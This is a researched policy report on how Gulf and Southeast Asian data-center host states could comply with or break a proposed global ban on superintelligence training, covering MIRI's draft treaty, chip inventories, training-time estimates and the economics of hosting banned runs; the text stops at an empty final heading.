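# Gulf states and other compute hosts under a global ban on superintelligence development

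## The proposed ban and the states that host foreign chips

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI far more capable than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. No global ban on developing it exists as of December 2026, though in late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for one. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that regards ASI as a threat to human survival, published a draft agreement that governments might sign, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops large-scale AI training worldwide.

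A global ban would have to cover states that do not lead in AI but are acquiring a good deal of the equipment. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and several others, called host states here, are building large data centers and filling them with chips that foreign companies design and make. If a ban outlawed large training runs, the chips in host states could still carry them out, and developers who could not legally train at home might pay well to use those chips. The ban's success would depend partly on whether host governments would allow this, for money or for standing, and whether the chip suppliers could prevent it.

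### Training, inference and chips

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for a given input. Training sets the parameters by passing data through the model, measuring the error in the output, adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeating the cycle an enormous number of times. Pre-training, usually the longest stage, gives the model its general abilities. Post-training then adapts it, for example to follow instructions. Inference means running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question, and does not change the parameters.

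The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses. 10^24 FLOP is a trillion trillion operations. AI chips reach such totals by doing many multiplications in parallel. Their computing capacity is usually measured against Nvidia's H100, which performs about 989 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit number format. One H100-equivalent is that much capacity, whichever chips supply it.

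Scher and colleagues assume that chips use a faster 8-bit format and run at half their theoretical speed. At that rate, a single H100 would still need 32 years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Training xAI's model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times as much, and was the largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. The last column below applies the same calculation to a run of that size.

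| Number of H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 3 hours | 58 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 1.6 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 16 years |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 1,000 years |

Developers can use fewer chips by training for longer, but only up to a point. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training scale since 2018, but a run that lasts years may be overtaken by one that starts later with better chips and methods. The largest runs therefore need tens of thousands of chips at once. These chips must constantly exchange partial results over very fast connections, so developers have mostly put them on one site.

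Inference is less demanding than training, since a single server can answer many users, but it runs on the same chips. A data center that a host state built to serve chatbots can also train a model if its internal connections are fast enough, so a ban on training has to cover data centers that currently do only harmless work.

### What the draft agreement would require

The draft agreement calls states that join "Parties" and states that stay out "non-Parties". Its central rule, in Article IV, prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Each Party must also prevent anyone within its jurisdiction from conducting such a run, so a host government that joins would be responsible for stopping foreign customers from conducting one in its data centers.

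Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP are allowed under supervision. The Party must report the run in advance, with the training code and data, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve it in writing at the facility. Runs below 10^22 FLOP have no oversight. Article IV caps further training at 10^23 FLOP for models that predate the agreement, and the treaty's technical body can grant exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. Inference on older models stays legal, so host states could keep selling the AI services that existed when the agreement took effect, as long as inspectors could verify that the chips were doing nothing else.

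The limit is low by current standards. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft reports that about 30 models had passed ten times that size by 2025. MIRI says it is cautious mainly because nobody knows how much training would produce ASI, and because better algorithms and data cut the training needed for a given ability roughly threefold each year, perhaps faster. A banned training run is therefore not necessarily dangerous. A host state with 1,000 H100s could break the ban in 12 days, but the resulting model would probably do nothing that older models can't already do. Matching the largest known run would take 500 times as much computation.

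Article V requires any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be housed in a declared facility, meaning a data center that the government has reported to the technical body and opened to inspection. A single rack-sized server of Nvidia's GB200 chips exceeds that limit. Parties have 120 days from entry into force to locate their clusters, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register, which they must update at least every 90 days. Any later transfer of chips needs 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Owners keep their property, and large data centers can stay where they are.

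States outside the agreement fare much worse. Under Article I, only Parties have the right to own or operate AI chips that could lead to ASI without supervision. Article VI therefore sets a presumption of approval for chip sales between Parties and of denial for sales to non-Parties. Even a Party needs the consent of both the United States and China to buy chipmaking equipment. Non-Parties would keep only remote access, which means using chips in another country over a network. The draft permits this on monitored chips, though Scher and colleagues note that the coalition could end it.

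An Executive Council, which starts with two members, the United States and China, has authority over all this. It acts by consensus, appoints the head of the Coalition Technical Body, which coordinates tracking and inspection, and can amend the agreement without the consent of other Parties. Either member can veto the technical body's decisions. The Council may add members or invite other Parties to its debates, but MIRI describes it as "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of these two powers. The earlier *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, provided for a council of 15, ten of them elected. The change speeds up decisions and gives host governments an obvious reason to object.

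Under Article XV, a state that wants to withdraw must give 12 months' notice. During that time, it must either transfer its large chip clusters to Council-approved control or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that the draft leaves out, including moving key AI infrastructure into third countries, where others could seize or destroy it if its owner withdrew. This safeguard would deliberately make those third countries host states.

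The draft could have avoided much of the problem by abolishing the chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that working data centers shorten breakout time, which is the time between a state deciding to break the ban and completing a dangerous model. They think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments scrapped existing chips and the industry that makes them. They chose to let the chips run to keep the benefits of existing AI, but this leaves host states with the means to break the ban.

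### Whether other states would follow

Scher and colleagues expect a coalition that includes the United States and China to attract nearly all other countries, some of them reluctantly, because of the two powers' influence and their lead in AI. But they warn that without global enforcement, the next closest actor would undermine a deal between the two, likely within a couple of years.

In a later post on states outside the agreement, MIRI calls it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join. It proposes offering them access to the coalition's computing clusters and AI technology, then imposing trade restrictions, sanctions and visa bans if that fails. MIRI reasons that most chip-rich countries depend heavily on trade and technology from the United States, China or both. The argument is plausible for the Gulf and Southeast Asia, but it rests on that dependence alone,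 since there is no record of a host state weighing such an offer. The post's own precedents are also awkward for the argument, because North Korea built nuclear weapons despite crippling sanctions and it took repeated sabotage to hold Iran back. Both had far less trade to lose than Singapore or the UAE, which helps MIRI's case but also makes them poor guides to how a rich and well-connected state would respond.

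Scher and colleagues support the estimate of a couple of years with a comparison of AI progress by country, so the figure reflects how far developers elsewhere trail the leaders. The gap could close sooner if a ban put American or Chinese researchers out of work and some of them moved to a country with idle chips. MIRI lists this kind of talent flight among the dangers, and the draft would forbid Parties and their people to assist prohibited research anywhere, including in non-Party states. It is untested how well such a rule would deter researchers who are offered large salaries.

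### What the host states are building

The largest project is in the UAE. In May 2025 the U.S. and Emirati presidents attended the launch of a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the largest such deployment outside the United States. Builders measure data centers by electrical power, and a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project. The first phase of the project, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster named Stargate UAE, was to have 200 megawatts running in 2026.

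The plan changed after Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain in March 2026. Officials now expect to spread the later phases over several sites and may put some buildings underground, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned. The redesign works against the aim of Article V of the draft agreement, which forbids Parties to house chips in so many places that monitoring becomes infeasible. A handful of declared sites would still comply, but outsiders would find it harder to confirm that the list was complete.

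Saudi Arabia's main data centre builder is Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. It plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity in the country, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Construction is at a much earlier stage. Humain and a second Saudi firm, DataVolt, have begun work on the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon on the Red Sea coast, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026).

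The other host states differ widely in what they offer:

- Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has set up an AI company, Qai, which plans data centers with the Canadian investor Brookfield.
- Malaysia has a fast-growing cluster in Johor, the state just across the strait from Singapore.
- Singapore is short of land and power. It froze new data centers in 2019 and has since released capacity in small, selective rounds.
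- Thailand is approving large projects, many of them in the industrial provinces east of Bangkok.
- Indonesia is building around Jakarta and on Batam, an island close to Singapore.
- Brazil attracts developers with renewable power, and TikTok has committed to a large data center in the northeastern state of Ceará.

### Supplier, government, operator and tenant

Each of these data centers involves four kinds of actor. The chip supplier designs and sells the hardware. For the Gulf projects this is mainly Nvidia, which needs a license from the US Commerce Department to export controlled chips. The host government controls the land, the power supply and the law, and is the one that would sign a treaty. The operator runs the data center from day to day. The tenant rents the chips and decides what to compute on them.

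In the Gulf, the host government and the operator are hard to tell apart. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, and the Saudi state owns Humain through its investment fund. Both companies are national champions, meaning state-backed firms through which a country pursues its ambitions in AI. Either government would have difficulty claiming ignorance of what its champion was doing.

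Hosting tenants is becoming a business in its own right. DataVolt wants to export computing from Neom, the Saudi development zone that includes Oxagon (Martin, *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM*, 2026). In October 2026 Humain extended its agreement with Nvidia by 84 megawatts, including 50 for an unnamed American customer (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). The first customer at Humain's Neom campus is Nebius (Arab News, *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*, 2026). Nebius is an Amsterdam cloud company that rents computing to others, so the people who train a model there may have no contract with any Saudi firm.

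A banned training run could therefore begin in several ways. A government could order one through a state-backed company, or let an operator sell computing time to a developer whose purpose they both knew. A tenant could also disguise the run and deceive both the government and the operator. Article IV of the draft agreement holds the host government responsible in every case, but threatening a government does little to stop a tenant it has not noticed, and a supplier's threat to withhold the next shipment mainly deters those who want more chips.

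### Evidence about a ban that does not exist

No host state has faced a ban on ASI, so every claim about how one would behave under it is an inference. Treaty drafts show what governments might have to accept. MIRI has written one, and eva b describes another on the forum LessWrong, for a coalition of middle powers (states other than the United States and China with real economic or diplomatic weight). Researchers can use theoretical models to work out when a state would gain from cheating, but the results depend on assumptions about rewards and penalties that nobody has measured.

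The record of American chip export controls comes closest to direct evidence, because the controls involve the same hardware and many of the same governments. However, their main purpose has been to keep advanced chips from China. Under the draft agreement, China would help enforce the rules, so a host state could no longer play the United States and China against each other.

Nuclear history provides the longest record of how states respond to such restrictions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside it, and North Korea did so after leaving it. A nuclear weapon protects the government that owns it, whereas MIRI believes ASI would endanger its builder along with everyone else. The comparison may therefore overstate the temptation to build ASI for leaders who share MIRI's view and understate it for those who expect ASI to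 be controllable.

The way host governments compete for chips now also may not predict how they would respond to a ban. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and MIRI suggests that an alarming crisis or near miss might create it. If that happened, Washington and Beijing would both be frightened, and the host governments might be too.

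## Counting the chips in host states and what they could train

Public figures for the chips in one Gulf state can differ more than tenfold because they describe different stages of a project. A company announces a data center, the US Commerce Department licenses the chips, the supplier delivers them, and the operator switches them on. On the same day in November 2025, Humain announced a plan to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips and Commerce authorized it to buy 35,000. If a ban stopped exports, a host state would have only the chips already delivered, and it could immediately train only on those already running.

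The table gives the latest public figure for each stage, with its date. It leaves out smaller data centers that serve ordinary cloud customers.

| Host and project | Announced | Licensed for export | Delivered | Switched on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE: whole Abu Dhabi campus | 5 GW (May 2025) | Approved companies need no license (July 2026) | No figure published | 0 MW (Nov. 2026) |
| UAE: Stargate UAE, the first phase | 1 GW (May 2025), with 200 MW due in 2026 | As above | No figure published | 0 MW (Nov. 2026) |
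| UAE: chips for G42 | 100,000 a year (draft deal, May 2025) | 35,000 (Nov. 2025), then no limit (July 2026) | A first batch, size undisclosed (May 2026) | No figure published |
| Saudi Arabia: chips for Humain | Up to 600,000 over three years, some of them in the US (Nov. 2025) | 35,000 (Nov. 2025) | Some Nvidia chips (Dec. 2025) | Some Nvidia and AMD chips, number undisclosed (Sept. 2026) |
| Saudi Arabia: Humain's expansion with Nvidia | About 27,000 chips, 84 MW (Oct. 2026) | None reported | None reported | First phase due from late 2026 |
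| Saudi Arabia: xAI with Humain | 500 MW (Nov. 2025) | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Qatar: Qai and US companies | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 (Nov. 2026) | Commerce has agreed to authorize them (Nov. 2026) | Some chips for Qai, number undisclosed (Oct. 2026) | No figure published |
| Malaysia: DayOne Nusajaya | 473 MW | No figure published | No figure published | 240 MW (Jan. 2026), probably 473 MW (Oct. 2026) |

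### The Gulf: large plans and few working chips

At full size, the Abu Dhabi campus could draw power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). Very little of it may exist yet. In May 2026 the Emirati embassy in Washington said the first advanced chips had arrived and the first 200 megawatts would come online "very soon" (quoted in Mujtaba, *200MW of US-UAE's Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*). Six months later, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* still showed no working capacity. It projected 200 megawatts for December 2026 and the full gigawatt for January 2028.

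Both the current figure of zero and the projections are uncertain. Epoch AI's latest satellite image of the site dates from November 2025, when two buildings were partly complete. Epoch estimated their opening date from the progress of a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate, which was more than a year late. The first buildings could already be running or still be months from opening.

Export licenses no longer limit the UAE much. The draft deal of May 2025 would have allowed it 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 (Malay Mail, 2025). The U.S. Department of Commerce then approved much less, authorizing G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, a chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). In July 2026 the department exempted G42, its cloud business Core42 and American companies in the UAE from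 licensing for AI chips (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026). Only the first batch had reached G42 by then (Just Security, *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, 2026). The remaining limits are money, supply and construction, and the war with Iran affects all of them. Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centers in Bahrain again in July, so working capacity in the Gulf can also shrink.

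Saudi Arabia has received fewer exemptions and is further behind its plans. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) describes Humain's 84-megawatt expansion in two parts. About 6,000 Blackwell chips would start to arrive in late 2026, and about 21,000 next-generation Vera Rubin chips would follow in mid-2027 if the parties sign final agreements. The American customer would take 50 of the second part's 70 megawatts, leaving at most about 12,000 of the 27,000 chips for Humain's own cloud.

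Other Saudi projects show the same gap between plans and equipment. Humain was still inviting bids to build a 100-megawatt site in Riyadh in October 2026, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). The next month it signed two loans, one to buy chips for about 25 megawatts and the other to pay for grid connections for up to 1 gigawatt, according to *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), a post on Nexithon Technologies' company blog. AMD, a second supplier, is further along. Its chips are already serving customers in Saudi Arabia, and Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports plans for up to 250 megawatts more from 2027.

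Some existing Saudi capacity would be little use for training. Semafor's *PIF's AI unit has already sold out its data center capacity* reported in 2025 that Humain and the American chip company Groq run what the two companies call the world's largest inference hub. Groq designed its chips to run finished models, so counting them with Nvidia's would overstate what Saudi Arabia could train.

The xAI project differs because it is intended partly for training. Elon Musk announced the 500-megawatt site during the Saudi crown prince's visit to Washington in November 2025 (Hancock 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*). Its first cluster would hold about 18,000 GB300s to help train future Grok models, according to Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN*. A leading developer has therefore already planned large-scale training in Saudi Arabia, though public reports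 do not show that any chips have reached the site.

Qatar came last and has the largest official allowance. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) provides for up to 100,000 advanced chips for Qai and 200,000 for Qatari data centers that American companies operate. The announcement does not name a chip model, so the computing capacity could vary several-fold. The total is much larger than the 35,000 chips approved for each of Qatar's neighbors in 2025, according to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026), though the UAE no longer has such a ceiling. Qatar has little installed so far. Qai was deploying its chips with MEEZA, a Qatari data center company, in October 2026, according to Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (2026).

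### Malaysia has more working chips than the Gulf projects

The largest working site in the table is in Johor. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates that it held 282,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026 and 584,000 by October. The October figure assumes that four buildings, nearly complete in the spring images, opened on schedule and were filled with chips. The January figure is firmer because DayOne, the operator, had reported 390 megawatts in service across its Johor sites.

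Nusajaya is large even by American standards. According to Epoch AI, the biggest AI data center in the world, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.475 million H100-equivalents, and the fifth biggest has 769,000. Nobody outside the business seems to know who owns the chips in Nusajaya. DayOne has worked with Oracle to serve ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, according to a trade article reposted by BeBeez, so at least some of its customers are foreign.

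Singapore's 2019 freeze on new data centers helped create the Johor cluster. Data centers were using 7% of Singapore's electricity at the time, and developers moved on to Johor (Fortune, 2025). Epoch AI's overview of the largest sites names two foreign facilities, both in Johor.

All these numbers are small compared with the world's stock. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Nusajaya's estimated capacity equals about 3% of that, and 35,000 GB300s equal less than 0.5%.

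### How long a training run would take

G42's original license can serve as an example. Calculating what the chips it covered could train requires their number, their speed, and their utilization, which is the share of that speed a real training run achieves.

1. One GB300 performs about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit format, two and a half times as many as an H100.
2. 35,000 of them perform 35,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 = 8.75 × 10^19 operations per second.
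3. At 40% utilization, which is typical of a well-run large cluster, the useful rate is 3.5 × 10^19.
4. Reaching 10^24 FLOP takes 10^24 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 28,600 seconds, or about 8 hours.
5. Reaching 10^26 FLOP takes a hundred times as long, about 33 days.

These assumptions are more cautious than those of Scher and colleagues, who assume 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed. Their assumptions would cut each training time by 60%. The license is also ambiguous, because Nvidia uses the name GB300 for both a single processor and a module that holds two. If Commerce counted modules, the chips could do the work in half the time.

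The same method works for larger sites. Epoch AI equates the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE with 253,000 H100s, or about 100,000 GB300s. SiliconANGLE (2025), citing Reuters, gave the same number of chips for the project. The full gigawatt would have eight times the computing capacity with five times the power, because later chips do more computation per watt.

| Chips | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^27 FLOP |
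|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's first Saudi cluster (18,000 GB300s) | 15 hours | 64 days | 11 months | 9 years |
| G42's or Humain's 2025 license (35,000 GB300s) | 8 hours | 33 days | 5 months | 4.5 years |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | 3 hours | 12 days | 58 days | 19 months |
| DayOne Nusajaya, October 2026 estimate | 72 minutes | 5 days | 25 days | 8 months |
| Stargate UAE, full 1 GW | 21 minutes | 35 hours | 7 days | 10 weeks |

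The third column of times is for a training run the size of the one used for Grok 4, which was released in 2025. Leading developers seldom publish training totals for their newer models, so the last column illustrates what those models could reach. Colossus 2 would need a little over three months to perform 5 × 10^27 operations if xAI used the whole site for one run.

A first batch of 3,500 GB300s, a tenth of G42's license, could reach the draft agreement's limit in just over three days. A run the size of Grok 4 would take about two months on the first part of Stargate UAE. A host would need roughly the full gigawatt to match the largest runs that American sites can now support, and Epoch AI does not expect that capacity before 2028. If a ban came first and stopped the remaining shipments, the UAE might never reach it.

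A ban would also make slow hardware less of a handicap, because legal developers would stop advancing. A host that took 19 months to finish a training run would be far behind its rivals without a ban, but under one, that run could produce the most capable model in the world if nobody detected it.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The times above cover only a final run that works on the first attempt. Developers first test designs and data on smaller models, and these experiments can use more computation than the final run. If they used three times as much, the 33-day run would become a project of more than four months, not counting pauses to study the results.

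A training run also needs the chips to be available and connected by fast links. Epoch AI counts neighboring buildings as one data center whether or not such links join them, so Nusajaya's 584,000 H100-equivalents may not work as a single cluster. Most are presumably in use by paying customers. A government that wanted them for a banned training run would have to evict those customers or find one that wanted to do the run itself.

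Data is a smaller obstacle, since developers can collect much of it from the public web, though the best material for training models to reason or write software takes skilled work to produce. Training methods are harder to get because leading developers keep many of theirs secret. A model trained with 2023 methods would be much weaker than one trained with 2026 methods and the same amount of computation. The engineers who know the newer methods therefore matter as much as the chips, and the best evidence of what Gulf teams can do is the models they have already trained.

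### Models trained by Gulf developers

The UAE's most ambitious model was Falcon 180B, which the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research center in Abu Dhabi, released in September 2023. The institute trained the model's 180 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × (1.8 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly four times the limit in the draft agreement. Outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, are around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about five times as much. Falcon's test results generally fell between those of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

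The gap has grown since then. The largest model in the institute's Falcon-H1 series, released in May 2025, has 34 billion parameters and was trained on up to 18 trillion tokens, which again took nearly 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Grok 4, released two months later, used more than 100 times as much compute. The UAE's developers could still train a model from scratch, but they had stopped increasing the scale of their training runs while the leading developers greatly increased theirs.

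Both countries have also built on other developers' work. K2 Think, a reasoning model from G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, started from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. Saudi Arabia's main model family, ALLaM, began at the Saudi data and AI authority and later moved to Humain. Several early versions started from Meta's Llama 2, but the developers trained one 7-billion-parameter version from scratch on about 5.2 trillion tokens, which comes to 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The draft agreement would have allowed that training run under supervision.

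Gulf developers have little experience training large models on chips at home. The Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 180B on as many as 4,096 chips rented from Amazon, and a G42 company trained the Arabic-English model Jais on a supercomputer in California. Emirati engineers have managed large runs, but mostly on machines that Americans maintained. Keeping tens of thousands of chips running together despite constant hardware failures is a separate skill, and Abu Dhabi would probably rely on the American partners at Stargate UAE for it.

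The two governments have also not been pushing hard to build frontier models. Before the war, Saudi officials had begun to emphasize applications over new models, and most recent Gulf deals apply existing technology in banking or industry, according to Just Security. This could change if a ban made frontier models scarce, but a government starting then would have to assemble a team for work its developers had never done at that scale.

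### Where the researchers come from

Only about 15% of the UAE's AI talent was educated in the country, according to a workforce report that Just Security cites. The figures for other countries are:

- over 50% in Saudi Arabia and Singapore
- nearly 70% in the United States
- over 90% in Israel.

The UAE figure is a rough measure of dependence on foreigners. It counts an Emirati with a foreign degree the same as an engineer on a two-year visa. It does not measure how many specialists a country has or how good they are, so Saudi Arabia's higher percentage does not mean it could assemble a better team. Still, most people with no family or citizenship in the UAE could leave if their employer began illegal work, and their own governments could threaten to prosecute them. A large training project needs many people to stay for months, so departures could stop it even if the chips kept running.

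Relying on migrant workers also has an advantage, because a country used to hiring abroad could quickly recruit researchers who lost their jobs to a ban. The war will probably make such hiring harder, according to Just Security.

### Openly released models as a starting point

A host state can start from a model that someone else has already trained. Many developers publish the parameters of their finished models, and anyone who downloads a copz can train it further, as K2 Think's developers did with an Alibaba model. By the same six-operations rule, training the Alibaba model had taken about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the draft agreement's limit. K2 Think's developers therefore had the results of a training run above the limit without performing one themselves.

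The additional training can take relatively little compute. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, used about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its base model V3. By its account, turning V3 into the reasoning model R1 took a further 147,000 chip-hours, or 5% as many. This extra training took roughly 10^23 FLOP, close to the cap that Article IV sets on further training of older models. At the 40% rate, 35,000 GB300s could perform that many operations in 48 minutes. The real process is slower because the model has to write out long attempts at problems before the system can score them, but a far smaller cluster than G42's would be enough.

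A ban on new releases would not remove the copies of models already on private disks. Enforcers would therefore have to watch for huge training runs and also for small additions to existing models, which a small host could make. Starting from an existing model also saves a team much of the work of choosing a design and preparing data.

How much danger open models add depends on what it would take to get from today's models to ASI. If it mainly takes a much larger training run, starting from an open model saves a host relatively little compute, and a few thousand chips will not be enough. If it mainly takes a better way to train existing models further, the chips already in several host states may be plenty, and the scarce resource is people who can find that method.

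### Which hosts could act alone

The UAE is better placed than any other Gulf state to train a model that breaks the ban. Its developers have carried out runs above 10^24 FLOP, and a working 200-megawatt cluster would give them far more computation than they have ever used. They could probably exceed the ban's limit without help. Surpassing the leading American companies' models would be much harder and would probably require foreign researchers. Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the user of Stargate UAE, so the government would first have to take the cluster from OpenAI or persuade the company to break the ban.

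Saudi Arabia could probably also exceed the limit, since a few thousand Nvidia chips would be enough, but it has less experience training large models. The xAI site would add more to its ability to train them than Humain's own purchases would, because a leading developer would bring staff and methods as well as chips. Qatar cannot do much until the chips it is allowed to buy are delivered, and two-thirds of those are meant for data centers run by American companies.

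Malaysia probably has the most computing power of the five today but no domestic developer that has trained a model at anything like this scale. A banned training run in Johor would almost certainly be a foreign tenant's project, and the Malaysian government might not know about it. Singapore has skilled researchers but little room for data centers, though a team there could rent chips in Johor and use them remotely.

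## Testing whether hosting banned training would pay

A host state with enough chips for a banned training run would still need a reason to allow one, and the simplest reason is money. In purely financial terms, hosting pays if

gain > p × loss

The gain is the customer's payment minus what lawful tenants would have paid for the same chips over the same months. The letter p stands for the chance that other governments discover the run and act on it, since a run that they notice and tolerate costs the host nothing. The loss has four parts:

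- new chips, meaning the profit from later shipments that suppliers would withhold
- lawful business, meaning rent from tenants who would leave, most of them running finished models
- foreign investments that other governments could freeze
- sanctions on trade, banking and travel

Only lawful rent has a market price, so the other values below are illustrations. The comparison also assumes that a government cares only about average results in dollars. A cautious ruler might refuse a bet that is profitable on average but could ruin the country.

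### What the chips earn lawfully

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment research institute in Washington, models the finances of a 100-megawatt data center. It assumes that a GB200, a chip slightly older than the GB300, rents for $10 an hour and has a paying user 70% of the time. The 35,000 GB300s in G42's original license would roughly fill such a site.

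1. A month has about 730 hours, so 35,000 chips supply 35,000 × 730 ≈ 25.6 million chip-hours.
2. At 70% use, tenants pay for 17.9 million of them.
3. At $10 each, the chips earn about $179 million a month, or $2.1 billion a year.

Other prices give similar results. For the B300, the processor in a GB300, *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives median prices in November 2026 of $9.32 on demand and $5.02 reserved in advance. *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a market price of $10.85 for the B300 later that month.

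| Price used | Per chip-hour | Share of hours paid for | Per month | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved median | $5.02 | 100% | $128 million | $1.5 billion |
| On-demand median | $9.32 | 70% | $167 million | $2.0 billion |
| Phillips-Robins and colleagues | $10.00 | 70% | $179 million | $2.1 billion |
| Late November market price | $10.85 | 70% | $194 million | $2.3 billion |

Sarı's index leaves out privately negotiated contracts, which the largest customers usually use. SpaceX, which runs xAI's Colossus data centers, charges such customers $10 to $12 for Blackwell chips, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. Ten dollars is therefore a reasonable working price. Once the chips are in place, nearly all of that is cash, because electricity generally costs an American AI data center less than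 10% of its revenue.

A ban would probably push these prices down. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, an older chip. SpaceX began offering them to others at around $5 per chip per hour, about 23% below the going rate. A ban would release many clusters at once. Rents would fall most for the tightly connected clusters that large training runs need, and some of those rents are now rising. *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive while groups of about 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper.

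### The premium a banned customer would have to pay

Suppose a customer wants 35,000 GB300s for about four months, the time needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP and its experiments. Lawful tenants would have paid around $780 million over that time. The host needs that much to cover its lost rent, plus p × loss to cover its risk.

The table shows the extra payment for three sizes of loss. The smallest, $4 billion, is about two years of lawful rent on the same chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues value a 100-megawatt American data center at roughly $10 billion over its life, so the middle loss, $20 billion, is about what a host would give up if suppliers refused to equip another 200 megawatts of data centers. The largest, $100 billion, is for a case in which other governments also freeze investments or impose sanctions. The figures in brackets show the customer's total bill as a multiple of lawful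 rent.

| Loss if other governments act | p = 10% | p = 50% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | $0.4 billion (1.5×) | $2 billion (3.6×) | $3.6 billion (5.6×) |
| $20 billion | $2 billion (3.6×) | $10 billion (14×) | $18 billion (24×) |
| $100 billion | $10 billion (14×) | $50 billion (65×) | $90 billion (116×) |

A host that expects to escape punishment for banned training, and has little to lose, could profit by charging one and a half times the normal rent. A host facing a 50% chance of losing $20 billion would need to charge 14 times the normal rent, or close to $11 billion in total.

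The premium depends on the loss and hardly at all on the length of the run. A run just above the draft agreement's limit would occupy the same chips for only eight hours and cost the host about $2 million in lost rent, yet it could bring the same punishment. No customer would pay billions for a model of that size when better ones are free to download. A host that wanted to break the ban for money would therefore look for one very large customer.

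### Who the customers would be

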